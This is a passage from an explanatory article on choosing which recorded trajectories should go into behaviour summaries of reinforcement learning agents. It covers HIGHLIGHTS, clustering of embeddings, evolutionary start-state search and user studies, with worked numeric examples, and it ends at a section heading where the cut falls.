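# Selecting trajectories to summarise what a reinforcement learning agent does

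## What a behaviour summary is and what it is made from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Such agents play video games, control robots and recommend medical treatments. A behaviour summary is a small set of recordings of an agent, or a video or text based on them, that gives a person an overall picture of how the agent acts. An explanation of a single decision might say why an agent prescribed one drug to one patient, while a summary would show several patients in different conditions and the treatment the agent chose for each.

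Watching the agent is a poor substitute for a summary. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Most of the recording is uninteresting, and a viewer who gives up early may miss the moments that matter. No one can read a list of what the agent would do in every possible situation either. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) points out that a car's situation depends on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and much else, and that even an experienced driver will never have considered many of the combinations, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car.

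### A small example agent

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) trained an agent simple enough to follow by hand. It moves one cell at a time around a grid that contains walls, lava and goal cells. The agent's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are up, down, left and right. Reaching a goal earns a reward of +1, falling into lava earns −1, and every other move earns −0.1, so a long route to a goal earns less in total than a short one. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

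Researchers describe this arrangement as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning aims at the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, the discounted sum of all rewards. The Q-value applies the same sum to one particular choice. It is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

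$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Suppose the agent is three moves from a goal, in a cell next to lava, and future rewards are not discounted ($\gamma=1$). Moving towards the goal earns −0.1 twice and then 1, so that action has a Q-value of 0.8. Stepping into the lava has a Q-value of −1. On open floor, also three moves from the goal, a step in the wrong direction leaves the agent four moves away and has a Q-value of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The gap between the two actions is 1.8 beside the lava and 0.2 on open floor, so the choice matters nine times as much beside the lava. A real agent has only estimates of these Q-values, and a badly trained agent's estimates can be wrong.

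Many agents learn online, by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Deshmukh and colleagues trained their agent offline, from a fixed set of recordings, and it never acted in the grid while learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the goal of this approach as learning a near-optimal policy from previously collected data. This is difficult because the policy that produced the data, called the behaviour policy, is often poor. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) notes that an offline agent also cannot collect new data to correct its mistakes.

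The grid agent learned from 60 trajectories (recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards), all from other reinforcement learning agents. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024), a reproduction of the work, describes a seven-by-seven grid and agents trained specifically to generate its data. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, observes that running a behaviour policy yields complete trajectories. Such data suit selection well because a person can watch each trajectory from start to finish, which would not be possible with unconnected single steps.

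### The selection problem

Amir and Amir gave the problem its usual form. From the recordings of an agent, choose a set $T$ of $k$ trajectories, each of which consists of $l$ consecutive states and the actions taken in them:

$$T=\langle t_1,\dots,t_k\rangle,\qquad t_j=\langle (s_i,a_i),\dots,(s_{i+l-1},a_{i+l-1})\rangle$$

The budget $k$ stands for the viewer's limited time and attention. Amir and Amir set $k$ to 5 and $l$ to 40 in their experiments with a Pac-Man game. Later work, such as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), kept the same definition.

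The definition fixes the size of a summary and leaves open what makes one summary better than another. For that, the problem needs a score $U(T)$ that expresses how well a set of trajectories serves a stated purpose. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool, the full collection of trajectories to choose from, the task becomes

$$\max_{T\subseteq\mathcal{D}} U(T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |T|=k$$

Selection methods differ almost entirely in their choice of $U$. Trying every possible set is rarely practical, because the number of sets grows very fast with the number of trajectories. The 60 grid recordings already allow about 5.5 million sets of five. Deshmukh and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories for another of their agents, a simulated running robot, which allow about eight trillion. Practical methods therefore tend to score trajectories one at a time or build up the set step by step.

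Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed finding the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering the whole range of states, instead of working to a fixed budget. A fixed budget suits a viewer with only five minutes, while the guarantee would suit someone who has to approve an agent before it is used and would rather watch for longer than miss a kind of situation.

The length $l$ also matters, because a trajectory can be too short or too long. Amir and Amir chose trajectories over single states because one second of a self-driving car's journey reveals very little without what came before and after. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) objected in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, so pointing to the whole trajectory doesn't show which part is meant. Deshmukh and colleagues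 had already cut their longer recordings into pieces of 30 steps for the submarine game Seaquest and 25 steps for the running robot, partly because the pieces grouped better by behaviour.

### Rollouts and training trajectories

A rollout is a trajectory produced by running the finished policy, while a training trajectory is one that the agent learned from. The same trajectory can be a rollout of one agent and a training trajectory of another, so the label depends on which agent the summary is about. For example, each of the 60 grid trajectories was produced by one agent and later used to train another. When an agent learns online, its training trajectories come from earlier versions of itself.

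Amir and Amir made their Pac-Man summaries from rollouts after training had ended, so the clips show the agents' final policies. They noted that their algorithm could also run during training without added overhead. A summary made during training would need more careful reading, because it could include behaviour that the agent later lost.

Training trajectories show what the agent had to learn from, which may include behaviour it never displays. When Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar grid trajectories, they labelled one group "falling into the lava". The Seaquest data contained a group in which the submarine bursts after hitting an enemy. Such trajectories can be valuable in training because they lower the estimated value of the actions that led to the bad outcome, so the agent learns to do something else. An agent can also follow a path that appears nowhere in its training data, by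 joining the beginning of one recorded route to the end of another.

Each kind of pool has its own kind of method, and *TREX* (2026) describes both as trajectory-based explanation. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir picks out important moments from the agent's own execution, while the trajectory attribution of Deshmukh and colleagues looks for the training trajectories behind a decision by retraining the agent without them. To collect rollouts, one needs the policy and somewhere safe to run it, usually a simulator. Training trajectories are available only if somebody kept the data, and the buyer of a ready-made agent may well have no way to get them.

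### Four grounds for choosing a trajectory

Four properties recur in the literature as reasons to put a trajectory into a summary:

- Typicality is how well a trajectory stands for behaviour that the agent shows often.
- Importance is how much the outcome depends on the action taken, usually computed from gaps between Q-values like those in the lava example.
- Influence is how much the learned policy, or its value estimates, would change if one removed the trajectory from the training data.
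- Teaching value is how much better a viewer can predict the agent after seeing the trajectory.

A trajectory can easily have some of these properties and lack others, and whether it is typical depends on which pool of trajectories it is compared with. In one published grid example, the trained agent moves down in cell (3,5), a decision that Deshmukh and colleagues traced to a training trajectory that leads into lava. This trajectory ranks high on influence by their measure. It also ranks high on importance, because it passes through a cell where one action loses a full point and another leads towards a goal. If the agent has learned to avoid lava, the trajectory is very untypical of the trained agent's behaviour. It may still be quite typical of the training data, which contained a whole group of such trajectories.

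What a trajectory teaches depends on the viewer. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) discusses two ways people might generalise from examples: they might infer what the agent is trying to achieve, or they might expect it to repeat the actions they saw in similar states. Shown the lava trajectory without comment, a viewer who infers goals would conclude that the agent seeks out lava, and a viewer who expects repetition would expect it to walk in. Either would have understood the agent better without the clip. A caption saying that another agent made this mistake during data collection would change what they conclude. An uneventful walk across open floor, by contrast, may be very typical of the finished agent but has almost no importance.

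In this example, Deshmukh and colleagues measured the influence of a group of similar trajectories, not of that one trajectory. They retrained the agent without one whole group at a time, then picked individual trajectories from the responsible group by how well they matched the situation. The group labelled "falling into the lava" accounted for none of the decisions in their tally for the grid, so ending in lava does not by itself make a training trajectory influential.

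### What people use summaries for

Amir and Amir tested summaries as a way to choose between agents. They showed people summaries of two Pac-Man agents, asked which one should play on their behalf, and paid a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. Summaries can also help people predict what an agent will do. A surgeon who knows a surgical robot's strategy can work with it more smoothly, and a passenger who can anticipate a self-driving car's behaviour is better prepared to take control where the car might perform badly. A related use is deciding how much autonomy to give an agent.

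All of these depend on what the trained agent does, so they require rollouts. Training trajectories would mislead. For example, if a car had learned from recordings of cautious human drivers, a passenger who watched those recordings would expect the car to be cautious, whether or not it had learned to be.

A user auditing training data wants to know which recordings shaped the policy, whether there were enough of them and what was missing. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) credit one method for this with showing whether the data are sufficient for learning the desired behaviour and what type of data is lacking. They are more doubtful about another method, arguing that knowing which training steps most influenced a decision does not yet show how to change the training to remove an unwanted behaviour.

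### Where the idea comes from

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne first set out the general programme in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), a conference paper that they expanded into the 2019 journal article. They wanted to give people an idea of an agent's behaviour in advance, whereas most earlier work explained individual decisions after the fact. They divided the task into three parts, which they illustrated with search-and-rescue robots.

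State extraction selects the situations to show and the agent's actions in them. State representation translates the agent's internal description of the world into terms a person can follow. For example, a rescue robot may work from raw sensor readings, but its operator would rather see a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. The interface presents the result and lets the user ask for more, such as the riskiest situations or those that best distinguish one robot from another. It also has to suit the agent. Video clips work for a robot, but a software financial adviser may need text or charts.

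Choosing trajectories belongs to state extraction, though the other parts affect the choice. For example, two recordings with different sensor readings may look identical on the operator's map, in which case showing both wastes one of the $k$ places in the summary.

The 2019 article was a position piece. For state extraction, it suggested choosing states of interest or examples from which a person could reconstruct the policy. More unusually, it suggested having people program their own agents for the same task and looking at where the programs branch, since those are the situations people consider worth telling apart. None of these suggestions involves the agent's training data. Trajectory attribution developed separately, from methods that trace an ordinary machine-learning model's output back to individual training examples.

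Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning have not fully separated these lines of work. Milani and colleagues sort explanations into three classes: those that identify which features of a state drove an action, those that refer to the learning process or the environment, and those that describe long-term behaviour, which they call policy-level. They sensibly place HIGHLIGHTS in the policy-level class and methods for finding influential training points in the learning-process class. But they then wrongly say that summaries such as those of HIGHLIGHTS are built from "experiences encountered by the agent during training", and that these show an operator which experiences influence the agent. The clips in the HIGHLIGHTS experiments came from simulations of agents that had finished training, so deleting a clip would not alter the agent.

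*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) is newer and larger, covering more than 250 papers. It classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of actions or a single action) and by how they explain it. Its policy summary family contains 29 works, 13 of which present sequences of states and actions. Saulières describes these sequences as produced by the agent acting through its own policy. But one of the 13, by Gottesman and colleagues, looks for recorded steps whose removal would most change the estimated Q-values, so it analyses the data. The same family also includes, under "critical states", work by Dao and colleagues on the states that most affected training. Anyone who takes a method from either survey therefore has to check in the original paper which agent made the recordings, and when.

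## Collecting trajectories and finding the typical ones

A summary can include only recorded behaviour, whatever rule is used to score the clips. If an agent always starts in the same place and follows much the same route, ten thousand rollouts may be hardly more informative than ten. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grid of connected rooms. An agent that began every training episode in the top-left room may, after training, walk to the goal along almost the same path each time and never enter the top-right room. Someone who plans to start it in the top-right room can't learn from those recordings how it will behave there.

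Choices made when collecting the pool of trajectories limit every later step. They include where episodes start, how many to record, which version of the policy to run, and whether the agent always takes its preferred action or keeps some of the randomness it had in training. The choice of what to store also matters. For example, a search for moments when the agent hesitated needs the probability of each action, which nobody can recover from a video.

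The pool also determines what counts as typical. If half the episodes start beside lava because a tester wanted to see more of it, behaviour beside lava becomes typical of the pool, however rare it is in use. Episodes should start where they will in practice if the pool is meant to show how often the agent does something, and in many other places too if it is meant to show everything the agent might do. The safest approach is to label each recording with how it was produced, so that a summary can include both kinds without readers mistaking a staged situation for a common one.

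### Steering the agent into unfamiliar states

The obvious way to widen a pool is to place the agent in random states of the simulator. The trouble is that many such states could never arise, and how the agent acts in them is of no interest. Frost and colleagues get around this by making the agent travel to the new state using ordinary moves, which guarantees that it can be reached. Their method has four steps:

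1. Run the trained policy and pause it at a random point.
2. Hand control to a second policy, the explorer, for a fixed number of moves, so that it takes the agent somewhere unusual.
3. Give control back to the trained policy and let it finish the episode.
4. Show the viewer videos of what the trained policy did from the new state onwards.

Frost and colleagues do not know where the agent will start once deployed, so they aim for an even spread over all the states it can reach. A user who expects only small changes could restrict the explorer to states near those seen in training.

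In a test of the method on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each participant watched ten videos of an agent starting in one room of a four-room grid, then answered ten questions about how it would behave when started elsewhere. One group saw random rollouts, another saw rollouts containing the states in which the agent was most certain of its action, and a third saw rollouts that continued from the explorer's states.

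In the first task, the agent started in a room from which it usually failed, and participants had to pick its real behaviour out of three videos. One of the two false videos came from a policy that always succeeded, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way. Participants who had seen random rollouts were right 4% of the time, those who had seen the high-certainty states 15%, and those who had seen the explorer's states 36%. Guessing would have given 33%. Each group had only ten people, though the third group's advantage was statistically significant.

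People who watched videos from the wider pool did only as well as guessing, but those who watched videos from the ordinary pool did far worse. This is probably because the ordinary videos showed an agent that kept succeeding, so many viewers chose the video in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that participants tended to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

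In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given state. Accuracy was 63%, 64% and 69% in the same order, with no significant difference. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, always answering "fail" would have scored about 75%, which is higher than all three results.

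The experiment was also an easy case for the method, because the grid was simple enough for Frost and colleagues to write a perfect explorer by hand. In a larger environment, the explorer would have to learn, and might learn badly. Frost and colleagues expect the method to help when the agent starts in a new but reachable place, or when the environment behaves differently in only a few spots. It is unlikely to help if the rules of movement change everywhere, because even a recording from the right state would then show the wrong outcome.

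### Searching for revealing starting states

Another approach is to search for starting states that make the agent behave in as many different ways as possible. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) does this with an evolutionary algorithm called REACT. It keeps a population of ten starting positions, each written as a string of bits. In every generation it makes new positions by combining two strings or flipping a bit, runs the unchanged policy from each new position, scores the resulting trajectories and keeps the best ten. The ten trajectories that remain after 40 generations are the summary.

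The score, or fitness, of a trajectory $\tau$ depends on the others already in the set $T$:

$$F(\tau,T)=D_g(\tau,T)+\min_{t\in T}\left\|\begin{pmatrix}D_l(\tau)\\C(\tau)\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}D_l(t)\\C(t)\end{pmatrix}\right\|$$

Here $D_g$, global diversity, is the average distance between the trajectory and the most similar other trajectory, divided by the greatest distance possible in the environment. $D_l$, local diversity, is the share of all positions that the trajectory visits, and $C$, certainty, is the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took. Suppose a trajectory on a nine-by-nine grid lies three cells on average from its nearest neighbour. The greatest possible distance is about 11.3 cells, so $D_g$ is about 0.27. If the closest other trajectory in the second term covers as many cells but has a certainty of 0.9 to this one's 0.6, that term adds 0.3, for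 a total of 0.57. A trajectory therefore scores well when it differs from the others. Low certainty alone does not raise the score, and a confident trajectory can score highly when most of the others are hesitant.

Altmann and colleagues trained agents from a single fixed start on two grids, one empty and one with holes that end the episode. They also trained a robot arm, FetchReach, to move its gripper to a target, and examined it at three stages of training. They compared sets of trajectories using a measure they call fidelity. The word usually means how accurately a summary reflects the agent, but here it means roughly how much total reward varies across the set, with longer trajectories counting for more. The table compares REACT with two alternatives, random starting positions and an evolutionary search that optimised this measure directly.

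| Agent | REACT | Random starts | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.37 | 1.68 | 2.49 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The usual training start always scored zero because it produced no variation. REACT clearly helped with the grid agents and the barely trained arm. On the empty grid, it also found starts from which the agent stood still, which random starts did not always find. For the better-trained arm, random starts did slightly better than REACT by this measure. By the end, the arm succeeded from nearly everywhere, so there was little variety left to find. REACT's trajectories still covered more of the space around the arm, which could reassure someone who wants to see the arm cope with extreme positions.

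A high score on this measure is weak evidence that a set is representative. A set of one great success and one complete failure would score highly even if the agent failed only once in ten thousand episodes. There was also no user study, so we don't know whether people understand an agent better after watching REACT's selection. REACT looks useful for adding behaviour that ordinary rollouts miss to a pool of trajectories, but its ten trajectories would give a misleading picture of normal behaviour because the algorithm discards trajectories that resemble the others.

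### Grouping similar trajectories

Finding the typical trajectories in a pool requires a way to tell which ones are alike. The most common procedure turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups trajectories whose embeddings are close together. Deshmukh and colleagues did this as the first stage of their attribution method, and the same steps work for a pool of rollouts.

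Long episodes first need cutting into shorter stretches. Deshmukh and colleagues chose the length partly by how much input their models could take at once. A fixed length is convenient, but a cut can fall in the middle of a manoeuvre. Rishav and colleagues instead divide each trajectory into distinct behaviours, then link the agent's decisions to those behaviours.

The next step feeds each stretch into a sequence model, a neural network that processes items in order. At each time step the model receives three items, namely what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it got, and for each it produces a vector (a list of numbers). A stretch of $T$ steps therefore yields $3T$ vectors, and the embedding is their average:

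$$\mathbf{t}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left(\mathbf{e}^{o}_{k}+\mathbf{e}^{a}_{k}+\mathbf{e}^{r}_{k}\right)$$

Deshmukh and colleagues borrowed averaging from language processing, where averaging a sentence's word vectors gives a vector for the whole sentence. They trained a small model for their grid and used ready-made transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, for the other two environments. Averaging gives stretches of any length an embedding of the same size. It can also obscure a brief event, since one decisive second contributes little to the average of a long stretch.

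A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups. The best-known one, K-means, starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. The user has to choose $k$. X-means, which Deshmukh and colleagues used, extends K-means to determine $k$ automatically, by splitting clusters where a statistical test supports the split. Their pools of 60, 717 and 1,000 trajectories gave 10, 8 and 10 clusters respectively.

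DBSCAN instead joins embeddings that have enough close neighbours and leaves out isolated ones as noise. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two methods, DBSCAN produced fewer clusters, with very uneven sizes. Its advantage is that it doesn't assume clusters are round. For a summary, though, the noise is worth checking before discarding it, because an isolated trajectory may be the only one in which the agent did something alarming.

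The trajectory nearest a cluster's centre represents the cluster, because the centre itself is an average and not a recording anyone could watch. The cluster's share of the pool serves as a weight, which the editor can state in a caption or use to set the trajectory's screen time.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) describes related work by Takagi and colleagues, which clusters an agent's internal representations of single states and shows non-experts the main transitions between clusters.

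### A worked example

Suppose a stretch lasts two steps and the sequence model produces three vectors per step, each with two numbers. The vectors are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 0) for the first step and (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 1) for the second. They add up to (6, 12), and dividing by six gives the embedding (1, 2).

Now take a pool of ten rollouts on a lava grid like the one described earlier, short enough to need no cutting. Rollout A has the embedding just calculated, and the others are B (2, 1), C (2, 2), D (2, 3), E (3, 2), F (2, 4), G (8, 2), H (9, 2), I (10, 5) and J (5, 9). They fall into three groups:

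| Members | Centre | Nearest member | Weight | What the agent does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | (2, 2.33) | C, at distance 0.33 | 60% | Takes a short route to a goal | 0.8 |
| G, H, I | (9, 3) | H, at distance 1 | 30% | Takes a long detour to a goal | 0.4 |
| J | (5, 9) | J | 10% | Wanders for 20 moves | −2.0 |

If the summary has room for three trajectories, it shows C, H and J. Without weights, a viewer might conclude that the agent gets lost a third of the time and earns −0.27 on average. Weighting each trajectory by its group's share of the pool gives an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−2.0) = 0.40. If there is room for only two, C and H still represent 90% of the pool, but the viewer doesn't learn that the agent sometimes gets lost.

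The weights depend on how the pool was collected. If a tester adds ten more rollouts from starting points that make the agent wander, J's group grows from 10% to 55%, although the agent hasn't changed. Cutting episodes into stretches also affects the weights. An episode of 300 steps yields ten stretches of 30 and an episode of 60 steps yields two, so the size of a cluster of stretches reflects how much time the agent spends on a behaviour rather than how many episodes contain it.

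### Grouping by the policy that made the data

Similar trajectories can come from agents with different policies. Two agents may drive along the same road for an hour and differ only in what they do at a yellow light. An embedding that averages over the whole journey would place their trajectories close together, which is fine for describing the journey but useless for telling the agents apart. In *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and Du (2025) address this by grouping trajectories according to the policy that produced them.

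Their algorithm, PG-Kmeans, resembles K-means with policies in place of centres. It starts from a random division of the trajectories and trains one policy per cluster to imitate the actions in it, a technique known as behaviour cloning. It then moves each trajectory to the policy most likely to have produced its actions, and repeats the two steps until no trajectory moves. In symbols, it looks for the assignment $c$ and policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ that maximise

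$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi_{c(i)}(a_{i,h}\mid s_{i,h})$$

where $a_{i,h}$ is the action taken in state $s_{i,h}$ at step $h$ of trajectory $i$. Suppose one policy gives the three actions of a short trajectory probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.65 and 0.08, so the trajectory goes to the first policy on the strength of a single decision.

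Hu and colleagues tested this on data from known sources and scored the clusters from 0 (unrelated to the true source) to 1 (a perfect match). On recordings of the running robot HalfCheetah, made by one mediocre and one expert agent, PG-Kmeans scored 0.99. K-means on embeddings from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, scored 0.00. The task was easier than the autoencoder result suggests, because simply grouping by total reward scored 0.97. The four-legged Ant robot is a better test, because grouping by reward scored only 0.05 on it, while PG-Kmeans scored 0.92.

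PG-Kmeans failed on two of the eight tasks, with scores of 0.12 and 0.02. In the first, the policies differed only near the start, so one network could imitate all of them with little error, and separating them would have reduced the error very little. Training was also unstable, and Hu and colleagues had to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result.

Sometimes the data don't show which policy produced a trajectory. If one trajectory turns left at a junction and another turns right, two different consistent policies must have produced them. A third trajectory that never reaches the junction could belong with either, so several groupings may be equally valid. Hu and colleagues proved that finding a consistent grouping is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case efficiently.

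Whether to group trajectories by similarity or by policy depends on what the pool contains. All the rollouts of one finished agent come from the same policy, so only grouping by similarity is useful. Training data often come from several sources, such as human drivers and older versions of the agent. An auditor who wants a typical example from each source should group by policy.

### Common, rare and otherwise interesting moments

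If an agent has few possible states, one can count how often each one occurs instead of clustering them. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) does this in Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping from log to log, to reach a lilypad. The agents perceived only which of six things, such as a car or water, lay in each of four directions, so there were at most 1,296 states. With full images as input, almost no state would occur twice, so states would have to be grouped somehow before counting.

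They looked for four kinds of "interestingness element", each of which marks moments worth showing. The simplest is frequency, that is, the states the agent visited most or least often. The next is how certain the agent is about its action. They measure the opposite, the evenness of its choices:

$$\xi(s)=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{a}p(a\mid s)\ln p(a\mid s)$$

where $p(a\mid s)$ is how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N$ is the number of actions. An agent that always does the same thing in a state has an evenness of 0, one that splits its choices equally between two of four actions has 0.5, and one that uses all four equally has 1.

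The third kind of element is a minimum or maximum of value, the total future reward the agent expects from a state. A minimum is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state that can follow it, and a maximum is one whose value is no lower. The last kind is a sequence, the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows the agent recovering from a bad situation. When there are more candidates than places in the summary, the method keeps the set of clips with the highest product of the largest and smallest distances between any two clips. The Frogger study used the difference in game score as the distance, to show the agents at different stages of the game.

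Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents. The first played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second saw cars from too far away and became so cautious that it often ran out of moves, reaching level 2.0. The third received an enormous penalty for drowning and would not jump onto a log, so it never fell in the river but also never got past level 1.

Sequeira and Gervasio told participants that the three agents were human players. Each of the 77 participants whose answers counted watched six of the eleven types of summary for all three agents. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. Participants said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, how far it could get and whether it needed help. The researchers compared these answers with the agents' records using a divergence that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The table gives some of the results. Its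 first two columns compare the three agents with one another, and the last is about where in the game the cautious agent needed practice.

| Clips shown | Level reached | Need for help | Cautious agent's weak spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Certain states | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
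| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| One clip of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Typical moments alone gave people an excellent idea of how far the agents could get but a poor idea of which ones needed help, while rare moments alone showed who needed help but not how far the agents could get. Mixing them gave a good idea of both, but was worse for judging where the drowning-averse agent spent its time. The divergence on that question was 0.07 with clips of frequent moments alone and 0.50 with the mixture. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single element works for every agent, and that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second, since clips of states where the agent was certain were enough to rank the agents correctly, even though they hid the drowning-averse agent's weak spots.

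Participants who saw a clip of each type judged agents poorly and were least confident in their answers. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them. Half of those clips also showed rare or uncertain moments, with nothing to mark them as unusual.

No summary did well at showing where the drowning-averse agent needed practice, partly because of how Sequeira and Gervasio measured that need. They counted the agent's deaths in each part of the game. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and participants who correctly said it needed to practise on the river were marked wrong.

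### How clusters can mislead

A clustering algorithm will usually return clusters whether or not they correspond to behaviours. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with 60 trajectories, both X-means and DBSCAN produced clusters that each contained only episodes of the same length. This did not happen with 250 trajectories. A summary based on the smaller pool would have presented one episode of each length as the agent's main behaviours, even though two episodes of equal length can end differently, one at a goal and the other in lava.

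They also found that the clusters changed between runs, and they recovered only one of three behaviours reported for Seaquest and none for HalfCheetah. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, judged the overall method more favourably, including with a different way of clustering, though people found its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a method can find training data that affect a decision even if its groups don't match any behaviour a person would name. A summary of typical behaviour, however, needs groups that make sense to the viewer.

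Some quick checks can catch the worst clusterings. One is to compare the clusters with simple facts about each trajectory, such as its length, starting position and total reward. If length alone predicts the cluster, the embeddings have added nothing. Another is to repeat the clustering with a different random seed and see whether the same trajectories stay together. A third is to watch a few trajectories far from the centre of each cluster. If they show something quite different from the central one, the caption "60% of episodes look like this" is false.

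### Random sampling as a fallback

Drawing trajectories at random avoids all these problems. Every trajectory has the same chance of selection, so over many draws the sample matches the pool in every respect, including ones that nobody thought to measure. Random sampling needs no embedding, no Q-values and no decision about what counts as similar. However, a small sample may contain several near-identical clips and can easily miss rare behaviour. How well people judge agents from random clips varies between studies.

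The choice between sampling random episodes and random moments affects the results, because longer episodes contain more moments. If an agent succeeds quickly and fails slowly, sampling moments draws from failed episodes more often than sampling episodes does.

One can also combine random choice with clustering by drawing a random member from each cluster, instead of the member nearest the centre, and keeping the weights. An average calculated from these draws, such as the expected reward, is unbiased even if the clusters are meaningless, because every trajectory still counts in proportion to its share of the pool. Choosing the nearest member can bias the average, because that member tends to be the most ordinary trajectory in its cluster. A cluster in which one episode in five ends in a crash would probably appear in the summary as safe.

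## Choosing moments where the agent's action matters most

The recording at the centre of a cluster shows the agent at its most ordinary and may leave out the few seconds that decided an episode. One way to find those seconds is to look for states in which a bad action would cost the agent a lot of reward. The usual measure is a state's importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values of the actions available there:

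$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

When every action leads to the same total reward, importance is zero and it makes no difference what the agent does.

Important states are not always common. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) illustrates this with CartPole, a task where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pole is near the centre most of the time, but the agent's decisions matter more when the pole is close to falling. A summary of the most frequent states would therefore mostly show a balanced pole.

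The measure comes from research on agents that teach other agents. According to *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), Clouse introduced it to estimate how confident a learner was. Torrey and Taylor used it to help a trained teacher, which could advise a student only a limited number of times, save its advice for the moments that mattered. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) reports that in Pac-Man, saving advice this way helped students slightly but consistently more than giving it all at the start. In a simplified StarCraft battle, the two strategies did not differ significantly. A summary has a similar limit, with a human viewer in place of the student.

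### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Amir and Amir runs the finished agent in a simulator and keeps clips of the most important states it meets. It chooses them while the simulation is running, so it never has to store whole games. At each step it does the following:

1. It adds the current state and action to a running record of the latest 40 and drops the oldest.
2. It calculates the importance of the current state from the agent's own Q-values.
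3. If the summary has a free place, or the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, the state gets a place. When the summary is full, the lowest-scoring clip drops out.
4. Ten states later, it saves the running record as the clip for that state.
5. It considers no further states until 50 have passed since the last addition, so that clips don't overlap.

The clips are kept in a priority queue, a list that makes its lowest-scoring member easy to find and remove. Suppose the five clips in the summary have scores of 80, 64, 52, 41 and 30. A new state with a score of 45 replaces the clip with 30, and the next state must then score above 41 to be added.

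With these settings, a clip contains the important state, the 29 states before it and the ten after it. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games for each summary. Games in Torrey and Taylor's version of Pac-Man end after at most 2,000 steps, so 50 games could contain up to 100,000 states. A summary of five clips shows 200 of them.

The gap between clips can make the algorithm miss a better moment. If it selects a state with a score of 45 and a state with a score of 90 follows 20 steps later, the second state falls within the gap but outside the clip, so the viewer never sees it. Storing all the scores first and then choosing the peaks would avoid this. Amir and Amir say their algorithm is easy to adapt to existing recordings.

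The published pseudo-code does not clear the running record between games, so an implementation should also do this. Otherwise, a clip of an important state near the start of a game may begin with the end of the previous game. If Pac-Man dies within ten states after an important moment, the clip will run on into the next game.

### Keeping the clips different

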